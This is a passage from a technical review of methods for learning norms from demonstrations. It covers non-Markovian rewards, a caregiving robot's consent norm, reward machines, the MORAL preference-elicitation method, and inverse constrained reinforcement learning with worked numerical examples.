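A conflict can also create a need for memory by itself. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses every day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. If we add the two values, the plans compare as follows:

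| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up following the worst of the four plans. To carry out the best plan, it has to remember that it has already played for a day. Pitis proves that under standard axioms of rational choice, objectives with different discount factors generally cannot be combined into a Markovian reward on the original states. Adding one number per objective to the state is enough to make such a reward possible.

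### The caregiving robot

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested IRL on a norm of consent. After a patient consents, a robot must give care at every step until the patient withdraws consent. It must then give none until the patient consents again. At each step the patient signals consent or withdrawal, each with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays silent. There are six states, defined by whether the robot gave care at the previous step and whether the patient is now signaling consent, withdrawal or nothing.

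The researchers ran 500 trials. In each, a planner programmed with the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps, and a standard IRL program learned a reward from them. The resulting policy then acted for 30 runs of 30 steps. In every trial, it took the wrong action in between 30% and 70% of steps, about as often as a coin toss would, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the patient wanted.

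Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to missing memory, because the state does not include the patient's current wish. But the state does include the robot's last action, so the robot can obey the norm from the first signal onwards by following every signal and repeating its last action when the patient is silent. Even behavioural cloning could learn this policy from the recordings.

The choice of features made the right policy impossible. The program learned one reward value for each of the six states. The robot's action affects only whether the next state records that it gave care, not what the patient signals. If giving care leads to a better score on average, it does so whatever the patient has just signaled. The optimal policy is therefore always to give care or never to give it, and either is wrong about half the time. A reward that depended on both the state and the action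 could have produced the right policy.

The example supports the paper's point after one small repair, which is to leave the robot's last action out of the state. A robot without memory then cannot determine the right action when the patient is silent. It can still follow the signals, but it will get about half of the silent steps wrong. Since the patient is silent 80% of the time, that is about 40% of all steps.

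### The objection that consent belongs in the state

Adding the patient's current wish to the state would let ordinary IRL work here. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that relying on this fix for norms in general requires one of three assumptions.

The authors think that designers in open social settings almost certainly cannot foresee every fact about the past that a norm might depend on. They add that knowing which facts matter is virtually the same as knowing the norm. The two are not quite the same, because a designer could record the latest consent signal without knowing whether consent obliges the robot to give care or merely permits it, and leave IRL to find that out. But the designer still has to think of consent, just as someone had to think of the parked vans.

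The state could also contain the agent's entire history. The agent would then never be in the same state twice, so what it learned about one state would not apply to any other. Arnold and colleagues suggested grouping histories that are morally alike, but IRL does not determine which histories are alike.

The last is that the learner can work out what to remember while it learns the norm. The authors accept that this would solve the problem, and suggest that recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from step to step, might do it. Their own method, norm inference, searches for a formula in temporal logic that fits the demonstrations, and each formula comes with a small machine that tracks the history it needs. They do not report learning the consent norm this way, so the experiment shows IRL failing but does not show that norm inference would succeed. They say only that their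 method could find the norm in principle and would take a long time.

They also concede that someone must supply the vocabulary for norm inference, such as a proposition that is true when the patient gives consent. Similarly, someone usually has to supply a list of features for IRL.

### Norm inference on agents that have no norms

Kasenberg and colleagues ran norm inference on the reverse problem, where the demonstrator maximizes a reward and follows no norm. They used a 4×4 grid in which moves went in the wrong direction 20% of the time. In each of 50 trials, they gave every cell a random reward, computed the optimal policy and recorded 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. They then used norm inference to search for short formulas that fitted the behaviour well, and a planner acted on those formulas.

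In many trials the planner collected nearly as much reward as the demonstrator, and the authors conclude that looking for norms can be useful even when there are none. But they don't report the average shortfall, and the task was probably easy for logical formulas. An agent in a small grid with fixed rewards will often head for a good cell and stay near it, which a short formula can describe. The test does not cover several norms or conflicts between them.

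### Learners that work out what to remember

Since 2018, researchers have built IRL methods that learn a memory along with the reward. Most use a reward machine, a small set of memory states, or nodes, with rules for moving between them when certain events occur. The reward depends on both the current node and the event. The caregiving robot needs only two nodes, "consent in force" and "no consent", and the patient's signals move the machine between them. Once the node is part of the state, the reward is Markovian again.

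Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer such machines from behaviour alone. They start with a random machine, change parts of it at random, and tend to keep changes that make the demonstrations more probable. In one of their three grid worlds, an agent must reach a charging station while avoiding lava and water, and if it gets wet, it must dry itself on a towel before charging. The drying requirement resembles a duty that follows a violation. The learned policy matched the demonstrator in this task and outperformed a noisy demonstrator in two coffee-delivery tasks. But the researchers gave the program the number of nodes in the machine, the events that mattered and the possible reward values.

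The method in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) needs only an upper limit on the number of nodes. It looks for pairs of histories after which the demonstrator acts differently in the same state. The machine must be at different nodes after those two histories, because otherwise nothing would explain the difference. A solver then finds the smallest machine that meets all these constraints. In the caregiving robot example, the demonstrator's action during silence depends on whether the last signal was consent or withdrawal, so the machine needs at least two nodes.

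With long enough histories, the method provably recovers a machine that explains the behaviour as well as the true one, but the recovered machine may still miss a norm. In one experiment, a robot must arrange blocks in two configurations, one after the other, without passing through a forbidden one. After it finishes, the robot moves at random whether or not it broke the prohibition. More than 1,000 machines with four nodes fitted this behaviour. A learner can discover that people keep track of a violation only if the violation changes how they act later.

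Both methods require a person to say which events count. A follow-up paper, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), removes that requirement and learns the events as well as the machine. This puts the third assumption into practice, but on a very small scale. The tests used 4×4 grids, and the method needs the demonstrator's exact action probabilities after each history. On one grid, considering every history of up to nine steps produced 414 million pairs to compare. Choosing informative histories reduced this to about 292,000. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay call the work a "foundational step" and not a complete practical solution.

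Neural networks with memory scale much better but are less dependable. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained networks to remember one bit, a task almost identical to the consent problem. Some symbols set the bit, some require the network to report it, and 80% are distractions. A recurrent network made no errors in any of its 100 training runs. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, made occasional errors on unusual sequences. The best remedies cut these errors tenfold but did not eliminate them. The transformers were tiny by 2026 standards, but the result shows that a network able to look back at a signal may still fail to act on it.

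Larger models can have a similar problem with rules given in words. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 language models on instructions meant to apply throughout a conversation. In one model, Mistral Large 3, obedience to prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while obedience to requirements stayed at 100%. Repeating the prohibitions early enough restored obedience.

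According to *BPP* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation, because adding past observations often makes them worse. Policies given past observations commonly learn to repeat their previous action instead of responding to what they currently observe. Repeating the previous action is correct for the caregiving robot while the patient is silent, but a robot that did this too strongly would miss the withdrawal of consent.

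*Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a task in which an agent sees its goal once, at a random moment, and must act on it later. Policies trained on the full history succeeded less often as the task got longer, and extra demonstrations seemed to stop helping. The paper's method uses a vision-language model during training to mark the moments worth remembering, and trains a compact memory to retain them. It outperformed the alternatives on tasks that required memory. However, people write the questions that the vision-language model answers about each frame, such as whether the salt has been put away, so for a norm of consent, someone would have to write a question about consent.

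So the original argument now holds only against IRL with a fixed state that leaves out something the norm depends on. Researchers have shown that a learner can discover the missing memory in small, fully known environments, but not yet that it can do so reliably from ordinary recordings of people. Even systems that store permissions explicitly often handle them badly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that run continuously, found that the few works on permissions offer ways to grant and check them but almost none to revoke them, so an agent may keep acting after consent has lapsed.

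### Memory does not make the norm readable

Suppose a recurrent network learns the consent norm perfectly, and the hospital then decides that consent should expire overnight. The network stores the patient's wish in numbers that nobody has labeled, so the hospital would probably have to record new demonstrations and retrain it. With a reward machine, an engineer could add a rule that moves the machine to "no consent" at midnight, provided people can recognize what its nodes and events mean. When a method learns the events from raw data, someone still has to work out what they mean. Kasenberg and colleagues themselves warn that the opacity of recurrent networks may make them unsuitable for ethical decisions.

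Even a readable reward machine usually outputs a single number. Suppose a patient has withdrawn consent and then starts to choke. This is a real norm conflict, and a machine with the right memory can record both facts. If the carers in the recordings step in, IRL will learn a higher reward for giving care in that situation. It would learn the same reward if the carers had thought that the withdrawal covered only washing and dressing, and so were not overriding any norm. To distinguish these two cases, the learner needs to represent each norm separately.

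## Learning a separate reward for each norm and asking people for the trade-off

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each state and action a vector reward, which is a list of numbers with one for each objective. For the choking patient, one number could measure whether the robot respects consent and another whether it protects the patient's life. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another. In the cyclist case, swerving and staying in lane are both Pareto-optimal, so the car still needs weights on the rewards to choose between them.

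In *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peschl (2021) set such a weight by hand. A robot learned from ten human demonstrations to rescue workers in a burning warehouse, and Peschl chose how much weight rescuing got relative to the robot's main task. Peschl warned that the learned reward would be inaccurate if the demonstrated norms were inconsistent with each other. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) therefore learns a separate reward from each demonstrator and finds the weights by asking a person questions.

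### Learning the rewards

MORAL, short for Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning, uses adversarial IRL, which trains two neural networks against each other. One is a policy that tries to act like the demonstrator. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given action came from the demonstrator and not from the policy:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking the action, and f is a function that the discriminator learns. The policy gets a higher reward when the discriminator classifies its actions as the demonstrator's. As the policy improves, the discriminator must detect subtler differences between the two. At the end of training, f serves as the demonstrator's reward. The networks take a picture of the whole grid as input, so nobody has to write a list of features.

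MORAL repeats this for each demonstrator. It then divides each reward by the size of the total the trained policy earns on it, so that no reward dominates just because its numbers are larger.

Learning one reward per demonstrator can combine several norms in a single reward. If a driver both stays in lane and protects pedestrians, the reward learned from that driver covers both norms, and changing its weight raises or lowers the priority of both together. To separate the norms, an engineer would need a different set of recordings for each.

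### Learning the weights

MORAL starts with a probability distribution over the possible weights. It trains a policy on the average weights, shows a person two trajectories from that training and asks which is better. The answer changes the distribution, and training continues with the new average. The chance that a person with weights w prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ is

P(τ₁ preferred | w) = exp(w·r(τ₁)) / (exp(w·r(τ₁)) + exp(w·r(τ₂)))

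where r(τ) lists the trajectory's total on each reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same exponential form as maximum-entropy IRL with only two trajectories to choose from. After each answer, MORAL multiplies the probability of every w by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose the car has one reward for staying in lane and another for not hitting people. Swerving scores −2 on the first and 0 on the second, while staying in lane scores 0 on the first and −2 on the second. For simplicity, suppose also that only three sets of weights are possible, all equally likely at first. The person answers that swerving is better.

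| Weight on lane, weight on people | Before | Chance of this answer | After one answer | After the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 33% | 23% | 15% | 6% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 33% | 77% | 51% | 66% |

The average weight on people rises from 0.50 to 0.61 and then to 0.68. A car that plans with the average weights swerves after the first answer.

To select which pair of trajectories people should compare next, MORAL uses the current distribution to predict the answer for each pair, then selects the pair whose less likely answer has the highest probability. Before any answers, this probability is 50%, the maximum, for swerving versus staying in lane. It is much lower when one trajectory is better on both rewards, so MORAL tends to select pairs in which the two rewards conflict. A weakness of this rule is that the probability is also 50% for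 two trajectories with identical rewards, although the answer would reveal nothing.

### Lost people, packages and vases

Peschl and colleagues first tested MORAL on a task called Emergency. A robot and six lost people start at random places on a 6×6 grid with a fire extinguisher in one corner. The robot has 75 steps and earns 0.1 for each one it spends at the extinguisher. This hand-written reward gives nothing for saving people, so the researchers learned a second reward from 50 demonstrations by a program trained to save as many people as possible. A simulated person then answered MORAL's 25 questions, always preferring the trajectory that saved more people or, if both saved the same number, the one with more time at the extinguisher.

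The final policy saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. After about 10 questions, the robot consistently saved everyone, but it gave up time at the extinguisher to do so. The researchers also trained a single reward from 1,000 answers, and the resulting policy saved 5.6 people but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. That training used neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward, so the comparison is uneven.

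Emergency is barely a norm conflict, because the robot has time to save everyone and then attend to the fire. The second task, Delivery, is closer to a conflict. On a 16×16 grid there are 12 places to deliver packages, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases that break if the robot steps on them. The robot has only 50 steps, so it has to neglect something. One simulated demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned tiles, and both avoided the vases. A hand-written reward covered the deliveries.

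The researchers repeated the training with many simulated people, each of whom wanted a certain ratio of deliveries to people helped to tiles cleaned, such as 3:1:1. After 25 questions, most policies came very close to the wanted ratio. The robot broke more vases when deliveries had a high weight, because the delivery reward ignores vases.

In another test, the researchers left out the delivery reward, and the simulated person always preferred the trajectory that broke more vases, but the robot still learned to break fewer. Both demonstrators had avoided vases, and MORAL does not allow negative weights, so the answers could not reverse that shared preference. Peschl and colleagues see this as protection against malicious answers, provided that every demonstrator behaved safely. By the same logic, honest answers could not reverse a bad habit that all the demonstrators shared.

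### Asking about situations that nobody recorded

Asking people about norm conflicts can settle the ratio of the weights, which recordings of rule-following leave open, but only if the learned rewards reflect what is at stake. Suppose all the demonstrations came from an empty road and the learned reward for protecting people is zero everywhere. The person again prefers the swerve. In the model, the swerve now lowers the reward for staying in lane and adds nothing for protecting people, so the only explanation for the answer is that the person cares little about staying in lane. With the three sets of weights above, the average weight on staying in lane falls from 0.50 to 0.42. The car still hits the cyclist, and it crosses the line more readily to pass the tractor.

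Rewards from adversarial IRL can also be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Peschl and colleagues found that performance dropped when they trained new policies on the learned rewards. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran MORAL on a simulated hopping robot. The robot's performance peaked midway through training and then steadily declined. They attribute the decline to MORAL fixing its rewards in advance, so that the robot eventually reaches situations the rewards don't fit.

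MORAL's questions cover only trajectories that its own policy has produced, so a car would have to meet a fallen cyclist in simulation before a person could be asked about one. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest, but did not build, a more ambitious system in which the learner poses new moral dilemmas to a person, and even invents worlds with bizarre dynamics, to find out what the person values. They think this would be easier with norms written in logic, because a program could then search for situations in which two formulas cannot both be true.

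### Trade-offs that no weights produce

Suppose a robot has to choose among three policies. One helps 10 people and cleans no tiles, another cleans 10 tiles and helps nobody, and a balanced one helps 4 people and cleans 4 tiles. With a weight of v on helping and 1 − v on cleaning, they score 10v, 10(1 − v) and 4. At least one of the first two scores 5 or more whatever the weights, so the robot never chooses the balanced one.

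If a person says they prefer the balanced policy, their answers will contradict each other in the model. Preferring it to the helping policy implies that v is below 0.4, and preferring it to the cleaning policy implies that v is above 0.6. The learner settles on 0.5 and picks one of the two policies that the person rejected.

The convex coverage set is the set of policies that some choice of weights selects. In this example, the robot could do better on average than the balanced policy by tossing a coin each morning to choose between the two lopsided ones, for an average of 5 of each. The restriction to this set therefore matters when people care about what happens each time, not just the average, as they often do with norms. A care robot that always respects one patient's consent and never another's has the same average as one that respects each patient's consent half the time, but few people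 would consider the two equivalent.

People may also not be weighing features. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of people who decided by a short decision tree and a learner that assumed they used weighted sums. At best, the learner found the weighted sum closest to the tree, and that sum still made many wrong predictions. When the mismatch was large, carefully chosen questions worked no better than random ones.

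### How reliable people's answers are

In both of MORAL's tasks, programs supplied the demonstrations and the answers, but people are less consistent than programs. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed on a case, individuals almost never changed their answers. In controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

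Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL with some answers replaced by random ones. With 10% random answers, the policies matched the desired ratios much less closely. With 30%, the policies were still slightly more accurate than those trained on perfect answers to randomly chosen questions. A random answer contradicts the intended one only half the time, so the inconsistency in the kidney study is roughly equivalent to 20–36% random answers. The Bradley–Terry model allows for some of this inconsistency, because in it answers vary more when the options are close. In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, well-chosen questions remained more efficient than random ones under that kind of noise. They lost this advantage when people changed their priorities drastically partway through and there were many features.

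People may also do something different from what they say. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man into its path. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, review an experiment in which 10% of participants endorsed pushing in a survey but 63% pushed in virtual reality. In another experiment, the figures were 41% and 54%. Responses to driving dilemmas seem to depend less on the method. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, compared virtual reality with text surveys for traffic dilemmas and got very similar results.

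When people's answers and actions differ, the actions are not necessarily better evidence of what they value. Pucci and Gagliardi also describe a simulator study in which drivers had two seconds, in poor visibility, to avoid a group of five pedestrians. More than a third failed to spare the five even when the alternative path was empty. IRL could wrongly infer from this that the drivers were indifferent to the pedestrians, whereas a survey would give them time to think.

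### When people disagree

MORAL can learn from demonstrators who disagree, but it relies on one person to choose the trade-off. Pooling several people's answers would not settle it fairly. If half of them prefer swerving and half prefer staying in lane, the best-fitting weights are equal and neither action scores higher. If 60% prefer swerving, the weights differ slightly, and a car that plans with them swerves every time.

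Adikari and colleagues avoid pooling by learning a separate reward from each person's comparisons. Their method, LEMUR, then trains several policies, each giving different weights to the people's rewards. In four simulated control tasks, it came closer to the results of training on the people's true rewards than pooling, averaging or MORAL did. Most of the tests used simulated people. In a small trial with human answers, the researchers themselves were the two teachers and answered 200 questions each.

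LEMUR does not learn how to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Each person picks a favourite from the finished policies, and the evaluation scores each choice separately. That makes sense for a product that each user can adjust. But a car on a public road can follow only one policy at a time, and the people it affects may have different favourites.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, look for groups of people with similar priorities. They ask people which of two trajectories better serves a particular value, such as safety, and which one they prefer overall. They use the answers about particular values to train one reward per value, shared by everyone. They then use the overall preferences to sort people into groups, each with its own weights and policy.

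The two questions could help show why a carer steps in when a patient chokes. A carer who thinks that stepping in overrides the patient's refusal would say that standing back respects consent more but that stepping in is better overall. A carer who thinks the refusal covered only washing and dressing would say that both actions respect consent equally. However, the method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, and these carers disagree about what consent requires.

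Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people. In a firefighting task, 15 people shared five different sets of weights. The method usually found four groups, and its predictions matched about 97% of the preferences held out from training. In a driving task with 28 people and 14 sets of weights, it found four to six groups, and its predictions matched 91%. The simulated people combined their values by weighted sums, as the method assumes. The researchers leave context-dependent priorities to future work.

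None of these methods determines whose answers should count. In the thesis behind MORAL, *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (2021), Peschl acknowledges that correctly translating human goals into a machine does not address which values it should have. For cars, the result could depend on who is asked. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* reports Bonnefon and colleagues' finding that people thought it more acceptable for a self-driving car to endanger fewer lives, even at its occupants' expense, but preferred to buy one that protected its occupants. A manufacturer that asked only its customers which car they wanted might therefore learn a lower weight for the cyclist than one that asked the public what the car ought to do.

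## Inferring rules from demonstrations as hard or soft constraints

The methods described so far treat a norm as something to weigh against other considerations. People more often state norms as limits on how to pursue a goal, as in "get to the station quickly without crossing the solid line." Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) separates the goal from the limits. An engineer specifies the reward for the task, and the learner infers from demonstrations which rules the demonstrator obeyed.

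*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges. In a simulator, the shortest route to the goal crosses the lower bridge. In the real world, a lion is on that bridge, so the expert takes the longer route over the upper one. A learner that knows the reward but not about the lion can infer that the lower bridge is forbidden, because otherwise the expert would have used it.

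This inference is reliable only if the reward is accurate. If a driver avoids a fast road because it is ugly, but the engineer's reward counts only travel time, the learner will infer a rule against using the road.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP with a cost function c and a budget α. The cost c(s, a) measures how badly an action breaks a rule. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget:

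E[c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + …] ≤ α

The rule is a hard constraint if the budget is zero, meaning the agent may never take an action that has a cost, and a soft constraint if the budget is larger. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a soft constraint lets the agent take high-cost actions as long as it is rarely in a position to take them.

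In the cyclist case, if there is some chance that a cyclist will fall, no policy can satisfy hard constraints against both crossing the line and hitting a person. A common training method assigns a penalty to breaking each rule and raises it for as long as the policy breaks that rule. Here it would raise the penalty for crossing until the car hit the cyclist, then raise the penalty for hitting people until the car swerved, and so on. The car's final behavior would depend on when training stopped.

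A budget makes the problem solvable, but it allows violations for bad reasons as well as good ones. Suppose the car may cross the line once in 100 trips on average, and a cyclist falls in front of it once in 100,000 trips. Swerving for cyclists uses a thousandth of the budget, and the car can use the rest to overtake tractors. On roads with few tractors, the car could cross to save much less time and still stay within the budget.

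Glazier and colleagues use "soft constraint" in another sense. Each violation carries a fixed penalty and there is no budget, so the penalty for a crossing is the same however many tractors the car meets.

### Forbidding what demonstrators never did

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer hard constraints with the maximum-entropy model. If C is a set of rules, the probability that the demonstrator produces trajectory τ is

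P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if τ breaks no rule in C, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over the trajectories that the rules allow. Adding a rule makes Z(C) smaller, which makes every remaining trajectory more probable. The best rule to add is therefore the one that eliminates the most probability without eliminating any demonstration.

Suppose the reward for the car behind the tractor counts only travel time. Without any rules, the model predicts that drivers will overtake across the line 73% of the time, stay behind the tractor 25% of the time and pull over to wait 2% of the time. In the recordings, every driver stays behind the tractor. Adding a rule against crossing the line raises the probability of staying behind from 25% to 93%. Also adding a rule against pulling over would raise it to 100%, but that gain is small and may be a coincidence.

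The algorithm adds one rule at a time, always the one that eliminates the most probability, and stops when the improvement falls below a threshold. Scobee and Sastry define the improvement as the drop in KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the recorded behaviour. In the tractor example, the first rule lowers the divergence by 1.31 and the second would lower it by 0.08. With the threshold of 0.1 from their main experiments, the learner would forbid crossing the line but not pulling over.

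They tested the algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations in a 9×9 grid and on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Before the volunteer test, they learned a reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also wrongly marked three squares as forbidden. In the simulated grid, it missed a rule against moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the other direction, so hardly any agent would have made that move even without the rule, and its absence from the demonstrations was no evidence of a rule.

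### What happens in a norm conflict

The algorithm defines the learned rule against crossing the line by a feature and forbids every action with that feature, so the rule applies in every state. It also forbids swerving around the cyclist, although no recording showed a driver choosing not to swerve. If nobody was on the road in the recordings, the learner has no rule against hitting people, and the car hits the cyclist.

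If the recordings include pedestrians and drivers who always brake, the learner may forbid both options. Scobee and Sastry call a state with no permitted actions an empty state. When the outcome of every action is certain, they also forbid any action that leads to an empty state, then any action that leads to a state with only such actions, and so on backwards. Under this rule, a car that could foresee the cyclist's fall would have to stay off the road. When outcomes are uncertain, they suggest rescaling the transition probabilities so that empty states never occur. They say the rescaled probabilities describe the recordings a teacher would select, not the real world. A car that planned with them would assume that cyclists never fall in front of it.

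Recording a justified violation creates a different problem. Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 drivers who stay behind tractors and one who swerves across the line to avoid hitting a cyclist. Under the rule "never cross the line", the swerve has probability zero, and so does the whole dataset, so the learner must reject the rule. It can still forbid the particular states in which a car would be overtaking a tractor, but those prohibitions don't carry over to another road, where the car crosses the line to overtake.

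Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a rule only if every demonstration obeys it perfectly, and they hope to relax this requirement in later work. Removing recordings that contain violations would let the method learn the rule, but it would also remove every conflict demonstration in which a driver broke it. The learner could keep both the rule and those recordings if it had a feature such as "crosses line with nobody in the way", but, as with the parked vans, somebody would have to think of that feature.

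*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to uncertain outcomes and also estimates how much risk the demonstrator tolerates. This could help with a driver who accepts a small chance of skidding over the line on a wet road, but it seems less suited to one who crosses deliberately and so is certain to break the rule.

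### Replacing the list of rules with a classifier

Checking candidate rules one by one is practical only when there are few states and actions. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network, ζ, that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each state and action, where 1 means permitted. Training raises ζ for what the expert did and lowers it for what the current policy does. The method then trains a new policy to earn reward while avoiding actions with a low ζ, and repeats both steps. A regulariser pushes ζ towards 1 to keep the number of prohibitions small.

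The method also worked on problems much larger than the grid. One simulated robot, an "ant" with 113 numbers describing its state, learned not to walk backwards past a line. The researchers then gave the learned constraint to a different robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. Both performed as well as an expert. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the robots got less reward than robots trained without any constraint.

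Although Anwar and colleagues set out to learn hard constraints, their classifier can represent degrees. In the training formula, ζ multiplies exp(R), and since

ζ · exp(R) = exp(R + log ζ)

an output of 0.01 has the same effect as a penalty of 4.6. One justified crossing would therefore raise ζ a little instead of making the rule impossible to learn. The policy, however, treats the result almost as a hard constraint. The researchers give it a very small budget, and only because no policy would satisfy a budget of exactly zero when ζ never quite reaches 1.

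### Obligations learned from a supermarket

Scobee and Sastry warn that if the learner can choose any set of rules, the best-fitting set forbids everything that nobody demonstrated. Scheutz and Little deliberately adopt that policy in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. If every demonstrator took the same action in a given state, their learner records that action as obligatory. If demonstrators took different actions, it records all of them as permitted. It forbids everything else unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary.

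They tested this in a simulated supermarket with norms against actions such as shoplifting, bumping into people and blocking the exit. In the task of finding a shopping basket, 1,000 demonstrations by a trained program produced an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions where the learner had to choose. With so few choices left, the learner completed the task almost every time from the start of training. An ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to do well.

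Most of these obligations are not norms. Walking north past the milk may just be the quickest route, as Scheutz and Little acknowledge. A second algorithm looks for more general obligations by comparing places that different shoppers all pass through and recording what changes there. It inferred from two shopping trips that a shopper must at some point get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave.

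Suppose a fire alarm goes off while a shopper is holding a basket of food. The demonstrations contain no alarms, so the first algorithm has no permitted action for this state. The second has learned that shoppers must pay and must leave, but not that leaving is now more important. Scheutz and Little note that a learner would not know how to get out of an unfamiliar state, and suggest that general obligations or a language model's background knowledge might help.

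If the recordings included one driver swerving around a cyclist, the first algorithm would make swerving obligatory in that exact state. This is the right answer, and the rule against crossing the line would still hold in other states. But if a driver drifted over the line by accident, the algorithm would make drifting obligatory in that state too.

### Learning a penalty for each rule

Glazier and colleagues' method, MESC-IRL, replaces prohibitions with penalties. It subtracts a learned penalty from the known task reward:

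R_learned = R_task − w·φ

Here φ lists the features of a step, including the agent's state and action, and w gives the penalty for each feature. Training works as in maximum-entropy IRL, so a justified violation in the demonstrations lowers the penalty but does not remove the rule.

Knowing the task reward lets the learner measure penalties on the same scale. Suppose each extra step reduces the reward by 4. If a demonstrator walks 12 extra steps to avoid breaking a rule but breaks it to save 13, the penalty for breaking it is between 48 and 52. With noisy demonstrators, the learner would need many such choices to estimate the penalty as precisely.

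The experiments used 9×9 grids. The researchers placed six forbidden squares, six blue ones and six green ones at random, with the start and goal at least eight moves apart. A step up, down, left or right carried a penalty of 4, a diagonal step about 5.7, and breaking any rule 50. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 10. Each action had a 10% chance of failing and being replaced by a random one. The learner received 100 demonstrations.

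The learner almost never inferred a rule that wasn't there, its behaviour was close to the demonstrations, and it became more accurate with more of them. In a separate test, penalties learned in one grid helped it learn faster and earn more reward in another with a different layout. To score these results, the researchers converted each penalty into a probability that the rule existed, so the scores show only indirectly whether the learned penalties were close to 50. Predicting which rule will be broken in a conflict requires the actual sizes of the penalties.

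With a penalty of 50 for breaking a rule and 4 for each step, an agent does better by breaking the rule once the lawful detour adds 13 or more steps, or 9 if they are all diagonal. Detours that long must be rare in such a small grid, because an agent can usually step around a forbidden square, so most recorded violations were probably slips. An agent passing next to a forbidden square has about a 1 in 80 chance of slipping onto it. The expected penalty is about 0.6, so avoiding the risk isn't worth one extra step. MESC-IRL can learn from demonstrations with slips like these, but Scobee and Sastry's method cannot learn a rule that any demonstration breaks.

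A long detour, like the tractor, is an obstacle rather than a norm conflict. The researchers don't report testing real norm conflicts separately. Every violation also carried the same penalty of 50, so the learner never had to infer that one norm matters more than another.

In their 2022 paper, they stopped counting the rules that the learner missed. They considered the count misleading because nobody can learn about a forbidden square in a corner that no sensible route goes near. Omitting the count is reasonable for finding a path through a grid, but missed rules are a serious problem for norm conflicts, because the norms that matter most in an emergency may be ones that everyday behaviour rarely tests.

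### Choosing between the goal and the rules at run time

In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) add a further stage. They train one policy on the task reward alone and another on the reward with the learned penalties, then combine the two whenever the agent acts.

The simplest of their probabilistic methods takes a weighted average of the two policies' action probabilities. The alternative is multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of how people's attention moves between considerations. A student choosing lunch thinks about taste, then health, then taste again, and each time the dishes that do well on that consideration become more appealing. The agent's two considerations are the two policies. At each step, it attends to one of them at random, with probabilities set by the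 researchers, and adds each action's advantage over the alternatives to that action's running total. Similar actions also reduce each other's totals. After a number of steps, the agent takes the action with the highest total.

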